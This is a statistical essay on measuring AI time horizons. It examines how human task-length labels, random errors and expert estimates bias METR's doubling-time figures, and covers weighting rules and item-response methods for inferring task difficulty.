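METR suspected that the time labels were inaccurate. It had converted each band to a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. A fix labelled "under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes, which implies that METR started the band at 1 minute, and a fix labelled 1 to 4 hours became 120 minutes. METR's baseliners took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes on four fixes from the shortest band and 131.6 minutes on two from the 1-to-4-hour band. The assigned times were about right for the longer fixes but too short by a factor of about eight for the short ones.

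Kwa and colleagues didn't calculate b from these figures, but a rough calculation is possible. The longer fixes take about 31 times as long as the short ones according to the labels (120/3.9), but only 4 times as long according to the measured times (131.6/32.9). So b is log 31/log 4, or about 2.5. Dividing 143 days by b gives about 58 days, which is much closer to the 70 that METR found than to 143, so stretched labels could explain the whole difference.

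This result is fragile because it depends on six timed tasks. The four short fixes took between 8 and 84 minutes, so their average is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. That alone would allow predicted doubling times from about 35 to 80 days. The 3.9 minutes also depends partly on where the shortest time band is set to start. If it had started at 5 minutes instead of 1, its fixes would have counted as 8.7 minutes, b would be 1.9 and the prediction would be 75 days. The developers also may not have misjudged the times, because METR's baseliners had to learn the code first, which adds proportionally more time to a short fix.

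The horizons themselves provide a check that doesn't use the six timed tasks:

| AI system | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

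Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, which is close to the estimate of b.

But the stretched scale does not explain why the SWE-bench horizons are so long. A line through the two timed bands maps a true length of 39 minutes to a label of about 6 minutes, but o1's horizon on SWE-bench Verified was 51 minutes. AI systems seem to do much better on these fixes than on METR's own tasks of the same measured length, perhaps because they were trained on the public code. If this advantage grew during 2024, it would account for some of the faster doubling, and the labels would account for less.

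### Random errors

Random errors in task length don't simply average out when METR fits the curve. If a task has a very long recorded time, that's probably partly because the people who tried it were slow or the researcher guessed high, so its true length is likely closer to the average.

Let λ be the share of the variance in recorded log times that comes from real differences between tasks, and let m be the average log time. If the true times and the errors both follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, then tasks with a given recorded time have, on average,

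log true time = m + λ(log recorded time − m)

An AI system passes half of the tasks whose true lengths centre on its horizon h. The recorded time of these tasks is what the fit reports as the horizon, so

log reported horizon = m + (log h − m)/λ

Random error thus moves every horizon away from the average task, multiplying its distance on the logarithmic scale by 1/λ. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the average task takes 30 minutes. An AI system with a true horizon of 2 hours is two doublings above the average, but the fit puts it 2.5 doublings above, at 2 hours 50 minutes. A true horizon of 7.5 minutes is estimated as 5.3 minutes. This extra spread makes the estimated doubling time too short, at λ times its true value.

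λ depends on the range of task lengths as well as on the errors. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of about 4. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05 in natural logarithms. Suppose that task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 10,000, that researchers estimated 29% of them, and that each of the other tasks has four timed successes. The variance of the true log lengths is then about 7.1 and that of the errors about 0.4, so λ is about 0.94 and the doubling time would be only 6% too short.

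Suppose the tasks were all long, spread evenly between 2 and 32 hours, and researchers had estimated all their times. The true variance would be only 0.64 and the error variance 1.10, so λ would be about 0.37. An AI system that was really one doubling above the average long task would look 2.7 doublings above it. With four timed successes for each task instead of estimates, λ would be 0.81. METR fits short and long tasks together, so its horizons won't be this far off, but the fit for the best AI systems depends heavily on the long tasks.

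Barry tried to measure the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The 50% horizons of AI systems before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little. The correction is very uncertain, because when Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. A simpler check, counting every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

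These calculations assume that an estimate is the true log time plus an independent error. That is reasonable for timed attempts, but a careful expert who knows little about a task may choose a time close to the usual one. If the expert moves estimates towards the usual time by the right amount, tasks estimated at 10 hours will take 10 hours on average, and the 50% horizon needs no correction even though the estimates contain large errors. If the expert moves them too far, horizons will be pulled towards the average task length instead of pushed away from it.

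To find out which applies, METR could take the tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time, and check whether those with the highest estimates took less time than estimated. It would have to select these tasks by estimate, because selecting by measured time would make the long tasks look underestimated.

### METR's noise test and the acceleration of 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random error themselves. They multiplied every task length by a random factor, drawn from the variation among real timed attempts, and recalculated when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times. In METR's post on the limits of its method, one of the paper's main authors says the added noise made very little difference. The author adds that even errors related to task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of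 roughly 10,000.

That is right if the errors are moderate. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were twice as overestimated as the shortest, b would be about 1.08 and the doubling time 7% too short. On SWE-bench Verified, the error differed by a factor of nearly eight between two bands. Even that mismatch would make b only about 1.2 if it were spread over METR's full range. It had a far larger effect on SWE-bench Verified because the measured times of the two bands differed by only a factor of four.

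However, the noise test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the recorded lengths contain errors before the test adds any, and because independent random factors can't reproduce the effect of a mistake that researchers make on all the long tasks. This kind of mistake is the basis of Tom Cunningham's concern about the acceleration of 2025.

How large an error it takes to produce a false acceleration depends on the period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart. At 196 days per doubling, the horizon should have doubled 1.4 times between them, but METR's January figures show 2.4 doublings. If tasks of several hours really take half as long as recorded, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 160 minutes instead of 320, and growth over those nine months was no faster than the long-run trend. A twofold error is quite plausible, since the estimates are often wrong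 by more than that, but most of them would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The acceleration is much harder to explain away over a longer period. GPT-4o, released a year and a half before Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new task set. The horizon doubled six times between the two models, but would have doubled fewer than three times at the long-run rate. For the long-run rate to account for this, the tasks METR estimates at several hours would have to take about a ninth as long.

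It isn't clear whether the recorded lengths of the long tasks are too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues expect them to be too short, because METR leaves out the people who failed. Barry expects most of the longest ones to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If the effect Kwa and colleagues describe is the larger of the two, progress in 2025 was even faster than METR reported.

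### The shape of the trend

A constant doubling time corresponds to a straight line on the logarithmic plot, but the trend may not be straight. Moss fitted four shapes to METR's newer data: a straight line, two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with the same average squared error in the predicted success rates, but their forecasts differ greatly. The upward curves reach long horizons sooner than the straight line, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month.

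A METR researcher replied that the record going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of these shapes. Moss then added the older AI systems and found that all four shapes still fitted about equally well. The record had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed closely.

Kwa and colleagues had already rejected growth by a fixed number of minutes each year and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a particular date, because both fit the record badly. But they accept that a curve that will level off later looks almost the same as steady doubling at first, so past data are little help in predicting when growth might stop.

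The main argument for an upward curve is that an AI system that could do every task an expert can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The METR author agrees that this is a good argument, but says there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up. In a forecast by the AI Futures group, changing only the assumption about that speed-up moves the arrival of an AI system that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

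## Rules for weighting judgement against measurement

METR bases a task's length on human completion times if it has valid ones, and on a researcher's estimate if it doesn't. But a single timed attempt is an unreliable measurement, and an estimate for the same task still contains some information. Statisticians have a standard rule for combining the two.

### Weighting each source by its error

The rule, called inverse-variance weighting, is to remove any known bias from each source and then average the sources, with weights proportional to one divided by each source's error variance (its average squared error). If the errors are independent, this gives the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average.

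Suppose an expert says that a task takes 8 hours, give or take a factor of 2, and similar timed tasks suggest 2 hours, give or take a factor of 1.4. "Give or take" here means one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, so the expert's figure implies roughly a two-in-three chance that the true time is between 4 and 16 hours. In natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

| | Expert | Similar timed tasks |
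|---|---|---|
| Suggested time | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Error variance | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 1 / variance | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Weight | 19% | 81% |

The combined log time is 0.19 × ln 8 + 0.81 × ln 2, or about 0.96, which corresponds to 2.6 hours. The expert's error is only about twice that of the timed tasks, but each weight is inversely proportional to the squared error, so the timed tasks get more than four times the weight. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(2.1 + 8.8), which corresponds to a factor of 1.35, only slightly better than the 1.4 for the timed tasks alone.

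If this expert's past tasks had typically taken 1.5 times as long as estimated, the analyst would first change the 8 hours to 12, and the combination would be 2.8 hours. The analyst should also examine the fourfold gap between the two sources before averaging them. If both error figures were right, a gap that large would occur only about 7% of the time, so the expert may have noticed something unusual about the task.

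Barry's error figures for METR's tasks imply that one researcher's estimate contains about as much information as half a timed attempt, if the estimate is unbiased and its error is independent. Adding it to a single attempt reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.2 to 1.9, but adding it to four attempts only reduces the error from 1.48 to 1.44. METR therefore loses little by ignoring estimates for tasks with several successful attempts, but it could use them for tasks with only one.

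### Where the error figures come from

An expert's own range is a poor guide to the expert's error because it is usually much too narrow. If the expert in the example had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.4, both sources would have received equal weight, and the combined estimate would have been 4 hours, apparently accurate to within a factor of 1.27. If the expert's real error was still a factor of 2, the combined error would be a factor of 1.47, and the analyst would have done better to ignore the expert.

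Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recommend using past errors instead. In their example, someone estimates a task at 10 hours and recalls ten similar tasks. Two of them took no more than 90% of the estimated time, and eight took no more than 150%. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the median outcome is 11.6 hours, so the person's tasks typically take 16% longer than estimated, and the typical error is a factor of 1.35. A short record can therefore be used to estimate both the bias to remove and the variance to use in the weights, although with ten cases both estimates are rough.

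If no past tasks have recorded times, an analyst can at least ask the same expert for each estimate twice. *Human judgment in planning and estimation of software projects*, a set of slides from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, cites a study in which professionals estimated the same tasks twice, a month apart. The median difference was about 50%. If that means one estimate was typically 1.5 times the other, the random error in a single estimate is also a factor of about 1.5. The expert's total error must be at least this large, but could be much larger, because asking twice doesn't reveal mistakes the expert makes both times.

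Analysts can also easily understate the error in an estimate based on timed tasks. Suppose nine similar tasks have times that vary by a factor of 2. Their average is accurate to within a factor of 1.26, but a tenth task will typically differ from that average by a factor of about 2.1. The weights should use the factor of 2.1, because the analyst is estimating the length of one particular task.

When one past case resembles the new task much more closely than the others do, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest weighting that case by the correlation between the times of such close pairs, and giving the rest of the weight to the average of the wider group. In their example, a hiker's most similar trip took 5 hours, but the hiker's usual pace implies 3 hours. The prediction is 4 hours if the correlation is 0.5, and 4.6 hours if it is 0.8.

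### Errors that go together

Two sources have correlated errors if they tend to be too high or too low on the same tasks. Their agreement is then weaker evidence. With s as the standard deviation of each source's error and ρ as the correlation between the errors, the best weight for the expert is

(s²(tasks) − ρ s(expert) s(tasks)) / (s²(expert) + s²(tasks) − 2ρ s(expert) s(tasks)).

In the example, this gives:

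| Correlation of errors | Expert's weight | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 2.6 hours | factor of 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 2.3 hours | factor of 1.39 |
| 0.49 | 0% | 2.0 hours | factor of 1.40 |
| 0.7 | −19% | 1.5 hours | factor of 1.38 |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two sources' errors is enough to remove most of the benefit of asking the expert. The weight in the last row is negative because the assumptions there are that both sources share an error and the expert exaggerates it. An expert figure far above the timed tasks is then a sign that both are too high. Analysts rarely know the correlation well enough to rely on a negative weight, so it is safer to use zero instead.

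An expert's errors become correlated with a measurement if the expert has seen it. Suppose the expert would have said 8 hours, but sees the measured 2 hours first and settles on 4. An analyst who treats this as an independent opinion, with the usual factor of 2, gets a combined estimate of 2.3 hours instead of 2.6. The timed tasks are counted twice, once directly and once through the expert, and the expert's own knowledge gets half the weight it should.

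The analyst could undo this by working out how far the expert moved towards the measurement, but nobody knows that distance. Experiments on the anchoring effect give a rough idea of it. The professionals who were told to ignore a customer's expectation of 40 or 800 hours still moved more than a third of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale. In a field experiment that Simula describes, some software companies read that the preliminary budget, equivalent to about 100 hours, reflected no knowledge of the real cost. Their median estimate was 724 hours, compared with 956 for the other companies, so they moved about an eighth of the way on the same scale. Experts would probably move further towards a real measurement, because it deserves some attention.

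An annotator who knows that AI systems pass a task may conclude that the task must be quick. If researchers then use the annotator's time estimates to show that AI systems succeed on short tasks, part of the relationship comes from the annotator's own reasoning. It is much easier to collect the estimates before annotators see the AI results than to correct the estimates later.

A combined estimate can be useless if its sources have correlated errors, even if every source looks reasonable. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) describes an experiment in which fourteen project leaders estimated the effort for a completed project by judgement, then with two commercial tools, and then combined the three results. Their judgement gave 28.4 months of work on average, one tool gave 27.7 and the other 48.5. The combined estimate was 27.7 months, but the project had taken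 eight. The leaders supplied the tools' inputs after making their own estimates, so their first impressions may have affected all the figures.

### Correcting estimates with a timed subset

An analyst can measure the experts' bias and error by timing some of the tasks. Suppose experts have estimated all 100 tasks in a benchmark, and there is money to time 20. The analyst picks the 20 at random from across the range of estimates, pays people to do them, and fits a straight line:

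log measured time = a + c × log estimate

The fit might show that the measured time is typically 1.5 × estimate^0.8, with both in hours, and that individual tasks differ from this by a factor of 1.8. The corrected time is then about 30 minutes for a task estimated at 15 minutes, 1.5 hours for one estimated at 1 hour, and just under 14 hours for one estimated at 16 hours. The analyst applies the same line to the 80 tasks that nobody timed.

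A slope below 1 can result from the experts exaggerating the differences between tasks or from random error in their estimates. The cause doesn't matter for predicting the other 80 tasks, as long as the experts estimated those in the same way.

The corrected times have two sources of error. Each task differs from the line for its own reasons, and these differences largely average out over 80 tasks. But the line is also uncertain because it depends on only 20 tasks, and any mistake in it affects all 80 corrected times. In this example, an analyst who treated the 80 errors as independent would report the average log time as accurate to within a factor of 1.07. With the uncertainty of the line included, the factor is at least 1.16.

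To carry that uncertainty into a time horizon, the analyst can draw 20 tasks at random from the timed ones, allowing repeats, then refit the line, recalculate the 80 corrected times and refit the success curve. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were timed. The analyst shouldn't add random scatter to each corrected time before fitting the curve, because that would create the kind of error that pushes horizons away from the average task. Scatter is needed for other questions, such as how many of the 80 tasks take longer than a day, because the corrected times are less spread out than the real ones.

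The method is least reliable when the timed tasks are shorter than the rest. Suppose the 20 timed tasks have estimates centred on 30 minutes, with a spread of a factor of 2. For a task estimated at 16 hours, the line alone is then uncertain by a factor of about 2. If five of the 20 had been 16-hour tasks, the factor would be only 1.3, but timing those five would take at least about 80 hours of work. Both factors assume the line stays straight. If experts leave out more of the work on long tasks, as the evidence on length-dependent bias suggests they may, timing short tasks won't show it.

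METR has timed so few of its longest tasks that a correction fitted to its timed tasks would rely heavily on extrapolation for the tasks that matter most to the newest horizons. Its six timed fixes from SWE-bench Verified show how inaccurate such extrapolation could be. A line through the two time bands has a slope of about 0.4 and, if extended, would predict 5 hours for a fix labelled 16 hours. But the labels in the longer band were about right, and if that continued, the fix would take more than 17 hours.

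### Experts against formulas

Both methods leave the final step to a formula, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether that is wise. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl summarised twenty studies comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually predicted better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of many studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Roughly half the studies showed little difference. The judges' experience didn't change the pattern. People did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which suggests that the extra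 information distracted them more than it helped.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave two reasons for the formulas' advantage. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and it weights each input by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past. Experts often give weight to things that don't matter, partly because they rarely get clear feedback on their judgements. Dawes also argued that people struggle to consider two or more aspects of a case at once. A simple linear rule does this by multiplying each measurement by a fixed weight and adding the results.

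The rule can be very simple. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a study of software maintenance in which a rule based only on whether a task was small or large predicted major unexpected problems better than the maintainers did. Complicated formulas tend to do worse than simple ones because they fit chance patterns in the old data. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite 97 comparisons from other fields in which complex statistical models had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones.

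Estimates of software effort don't follow Meehl's pattern. Jørgensen's 2007 review found sixteen studies that compared experts with formulas. The average expert was more accurate than the average formula in ten of them and less accurate in six. In the twelve studies with usable figures, the average error, weighted by the number of estimates in each study, was 99% for experts and 107% for formulas. Without one laboratory study whose estimates were very inaccurate, both averages were 78%. The six field studies split evenly between experts and formulas, with no large differences in accuracy.

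These comparisons may be biased toward either method. Researchers who built a formula and found it less accurate than experts may not have published the result, which would make formulas look better than they are. Experts' estimates may also come true partly because people work to meet them, which would overstate the experts' accuracy. In one company, the formula and the experts did equally well on projects of similar difficulty. The formula had first appeared more accurate because nobody had used it on the hardest projects.

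### What experts know that a formula doesn't

The results probably differ because software experts usually have information the formula lacks. They have read the requirements, talked to the client and worked with the developers. In Jørgensen's review, experts who had only the formula's inputs made an average error of 157%, compared with 36% for experts who knew more.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because one expert accounts for part of the 157%. In one of the studies, five professionals estimated ten projects from a list of 37 attributes, without seeing the specifications. The best, who compared each project with similar past ones, had an average error of 32%. The worst, whose experience was in military software, averaged 1,107%, which raised the group's average from 96% to 298%. The average expert beat the average formula in three of the four studies where both had the same information,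 so extra knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Poorly fitted formulas are probably another part of the explanation. The average expert beat formulas that used general industry figures in four studies and lost to them in one, with one mixed result. Against formulas fitted to data from the same organisation or similar projects, the average expert won in two studies and lost in four, with three mixed results.

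Combining an expert's judgement with a formula should help if the two use different information. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with simple statistical models in five business situations. A combination beat both the manager and the model every time. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two alone, a 16% improvement. They also examined weighting the two equally. Only four studies in Jørgensen's review tested combinations, and the combinations were about as accurate as the best single method.

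Equal weights can make an estimate less accurate than the better source alone, though they are attractive when nobody knows the error variances. If the errors are independent, an equal average beats the better source only when the worse source has less than three times its error variance. So if timed tasks are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4, giving an expert equal weight makes sense only if the expert is typically wrong by a factor of less than about 1.8. The expert in the 8-hour example is typically wrong by a factor of 2, which is too much for equal weight.

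Another way to use an expert's knowledge is to let the expert adjust the formula's answer. Meehl accepted that this is right when the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula omits. His example was a broken leg, which should override any prediction based on a person's usual habits. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that people too often treat ordinary cases as such exceptions. Fildes and colleagues (2009) found a pattern consistent with this in the sales forecasts of supply-chain companies. Large manual adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, but small ones often made them worse, and downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones. People probably make large changes when they have a definite reason, and small ones when they just feel that the number looks wrong.

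In a benchmark task, a broken leg might be a missing file that makes the task impossible or a test that rejects correct solutions. An evaluator could require the expert to name such a fact before changing a task's length, and could keep the original figure to check later whether the changes helped.

### Feedback and stability in AI benchmarks

Experts are more likely to deserve weight if they have had prompt and accurate feedback on similar judgements, but even then they learn slowly. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software professionals estimated how long other developers had taken on 30 tasks, and learned the actual time after each estimate. Their 90% ranges contained the true time for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. The developers who labelled SWE-bench Verified made similar estimates but had no recorded times to learn from.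 METR's researchers can compare their estimates with measured times, though mostly for tasks shorter than eight hours.

Annotators have information that a formula lacks. They can read a bug report and see that a one-line fix will take hours to find, while a formula that uses the length of the fix would class it as trivial. People have an even larger advantage in judging what a score means for their own workplace, because the benchmark contains nothing about it.

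A formula also needs a stable relationship between its inputs and the outcome. Jørgensen cites a study by Sanders and Ritzman in which statistical models forecast better in stable periods and people forecast better in unstable ones. The time an unaided person takes on a fixed task should change little from year to year, so a correction fitted to timed tasks should remain valid for that benchmark. The relationship between task length and AI success is less stable, because each new generation of AI systems has its own strengths, such as research engineering for Claude Opus 4.6.

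Experts can't necessarily predict what AI systems will do where formulas fail. In METR's trial with experienced developers, the economists and machine-learning experts forecast that AI would save a lot of time, but the developers were slower with it. The experts had little feedback on that kind of question, and judgement has no obvious advantage over formulas in an unstable situation if nobody has been able to learn from earlier cases.

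For tasks of up to a few hours, benchmark builders can practically time a sample, so they should correct the experts' estimates with a fitted line and weight the sources by their measured errors. Too few tasks of a week or more have been timed to measure either source's error. It is then reasonable to average the two equally on a logarithmic scale, but the precision of the result is unknown. If an expert estimates 80 hours and a line fitted to shorter tasks gives 40, the average is about 57 hours. The analyst should also show how the time horizon changes when the task is counted as 40 hours or as 80.

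## Inferring task difficulty from AI results

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and estimating how long they would take is hard, but benchmark results also give some evidence of a task's difficulty. They show which tasks nearly every AI system passes and which only the best systems pass, and the second group is probably hard, at least for AI. If difficulty for AI closely follows the time people need, these results could be used to estimate human times for benchmarks on which nobody has been timed.

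### Reading difficulty from passes and failures

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. It comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Suppose four AI systems attempt six tasks, with these results:

| AI system | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
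|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| D | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Tasks 3 and 5 each have two passes, but the passes on task 3 come from the two strongest systems. B and C failed task 5, while A passed it despite otherwise passing only the easiest task. Perhaps task 5 depends on luck or on an unusual piece of knowledge.

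The two-parameter version of the theory allows for this difference. It gives the chance that AI system j passes task i as

success probability = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's latent difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's horizon formula. The parameter a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. When a is zero, the chance of passing doesn't depend on ability.

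Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results most probable. Task 5 would get a low discrimination, so passing it is weak evidence of skill. A and B both passed two tasks, but B would get the higher ability estimate because one of A's passes was on task 5.

The method also works when some results are missing, as long as there is enough overlap in which tasks the systems tried. Suppose two tasks each have a 50% pass rate, but only systems from 2023 tried the first and only systems from 2025 tried the second. The second task is almost certainly harder. Item response theory can detect this from the systems' results on other tasks.

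### Tying the scale to human time

The results determine abilities and difficulties only relative to each other. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, and a difficulty of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to other estimates from the same data.

Human times can supply the unit. The analyst takes the tasks that have both a latent difficulty and a human time, and fits a line:

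log human time = intercept + slope × latent difficulty

METR's horizon formula skips this step and uses the logarithm of human time in place of b. Estimating b separately lets the analyst check how well human time predicts difficulty, and then predict a human time for tasks that don't have one.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) inferred task difficulty from AI results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, GDPval and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. They had results for 51% of the possible pairs of AI system and task. When they deleted half of these results at random and estimated the difficulties again, the ranking of the tasks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97).

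On METR's tasks, latent difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute task should take a person about 115 minutes.

An R² of 0.81 still allows large errors on single tasks, because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. If their lengths are spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 10,000, the unexplained 19% of the variance means that the predicted and measured times for a task typically differ by a factor of about 3.2. Some of that difference is error in the human times. A time predicted this way seems to be about as reliable as one researcher's estimate, which is typically off by a factor of about 2.9 according to Barry's figures.

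### Predictions for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench

For SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times rose with the developers' time bands and matched them better than the alternatives Liu and colleagues tried. One alternative used each task's pass rate as its difficulty and produced times that were too short. Another asked the language models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for estimates, which were too similar to separate the longer bands.

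However, most of BRIDGE's predictions for this benchmark cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, while the developers labelled 306 of the 500 fixes as taking more than 15 minutes. METR's timing suggested that the developers' labels for the short fixes were, if anything, too low. BRIDGE's predictions are probably short because AI systems seem to have an advantage on these public fixes, so a method based only on AI results would underestimate how long people need.

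Liu and colleagues report that 92.3% of their predictions for Cybench fell between half and twice the recorded first-solve time, with an R² of 0.45. Times predicted from pass rates were much too short. This makes sense because mostly recent and capable AI systems attempted Cybench, while METR's results go back to GPT-2, so a high pass rate on Cybench doesn't mean an exercise is easy.

If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the 92.3% and the R² of 0.45 together imply that the exercises' actual times typically varied by a factor of only 1.7 or less. In that case, predicting the same typical time for every exercise would have put at least 80% of them inside the band. Cybench exercises range from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours, but Liu and colleagues left out those that no AI system solved, which were probably among the longest. Even a prediction that matches a first-solve time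 may be several times too short for a typical professional.

For MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues counted each competition as three tasks with different pass marks. Predicted times for submitting a valid entry ranged from under a minute to several hours, while those for winning a medal were mostly 4 to 64 hours. It makes sense that medals would take longer, and the difference shows how much an inferred time depends on the scoring rule. On GDPval, Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers with no expert's work to compare against, and the most common predictions were again 4 to 15 minutes. The method infers shorter times for tasks that AIs seem to find easier, so a lenient scorer lowers its predictions.

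### Asking language models for the time

The language models' estimates for Cybench put the exercises in roughly the right order but were consistently too long. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because their instructions described an experienced person working alone, whereas Liu and colleagues compared their answers with the times of winning teams. For SWE-bench Verified, the instructions listed typical times for easy and hard fixes and advised the models to "err slightly toward higher estimates when uncertain". Anchors are known to affect human estimates, so some of the models' errors may come from how the question was worded.

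Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a better test, which used 1,000 software tasks that each had both a developer's time estimate and a tracked time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description of each task.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
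| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten timed examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as "only slightly worse" than the developers' is fair for the ranking of tasks, but not for their lengths. Based on the squared correlations, the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in log times and Claude's for about 21%. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code, and they may have worked to meet their own estimates. The ten examples slightly improved the correlation of log times but made the ranking worse, so it isn't clear that they helped.

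Claude's estimates were also too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Human estimates err in the same way, but less. Using Claude's estimates as task lengths would make AI progress look slower than it was.

Rewording the question made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. That rules out one source of noise, but a language model can repeat the same mistake under every wording.

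Language models' errors can also depend on whose time they estimate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to predict how long they themselves would take, and most of the forecasts were too high. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Tuning may improve the estimates. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes language models as "notoriously bad" at making them but reports a log correlation of 0.74 for a system the company tuned. Cognition sells the coding agent whose value these estimates are meant to show, so an outside test would be more convincing.

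People already rely on estimates of this kind. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations took and how long it would have taken without AI, and calculated an average time saving of about 80%. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same definition, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. If a language model estimates that a job would take 40 minutes without AI when it would really take 20, the calculated saving factor doubles.

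### Human time as a starting point

BRIDGE estimates difficulty from AI results and brings in human time afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian use both together in their reanalysis of METR's data. A task's human time gives a first guess at its difficulty, called a prior, which the AI results then adjust. Suppose the estimate from human time is 0, give or take 1, and the estimate from AI results alone is 2, give or take 0.5. Weighting the two by their precision gives 1.6. If few systems have attempted the task, the estimate stays close to the first guess.

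Their statistical model also allows for related tasks being hard or easy together, and for repeated runs on a task being less informative than independent runs would be. If an AI system's runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were. Eight failures on one task are therefore much weaker evidence about a system's ability than single failures on eight tasks.

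The curve that converts human time into difficulty matters most for reading METR's plot. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have quite similar chances of success at every task length.

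BRIDGE assumes a straight line, but where the true curve is flat, a small difference in difficulty could correspond to a large difference in human time, and we can hardly tell a 2-minute task from a 30-minute one using AI results. BRIDGE's most common predictions for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval fall in this range.

To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four, so no task helped to predict its own family. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. The new method beat a straight line with a shared slope on all 12. The 12 scores overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate successes. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems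 the improvement could have been due to chance. The two methods give nearly the same curves for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability to fit METR's plot, and the two matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's published horizons matched the corrected ones. So METR's plot probably shows the growth in ability well but has misleading labels in minutes over part of the range. For tasks longer than those METR has now, the curve could also flatten or steepen again, and a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

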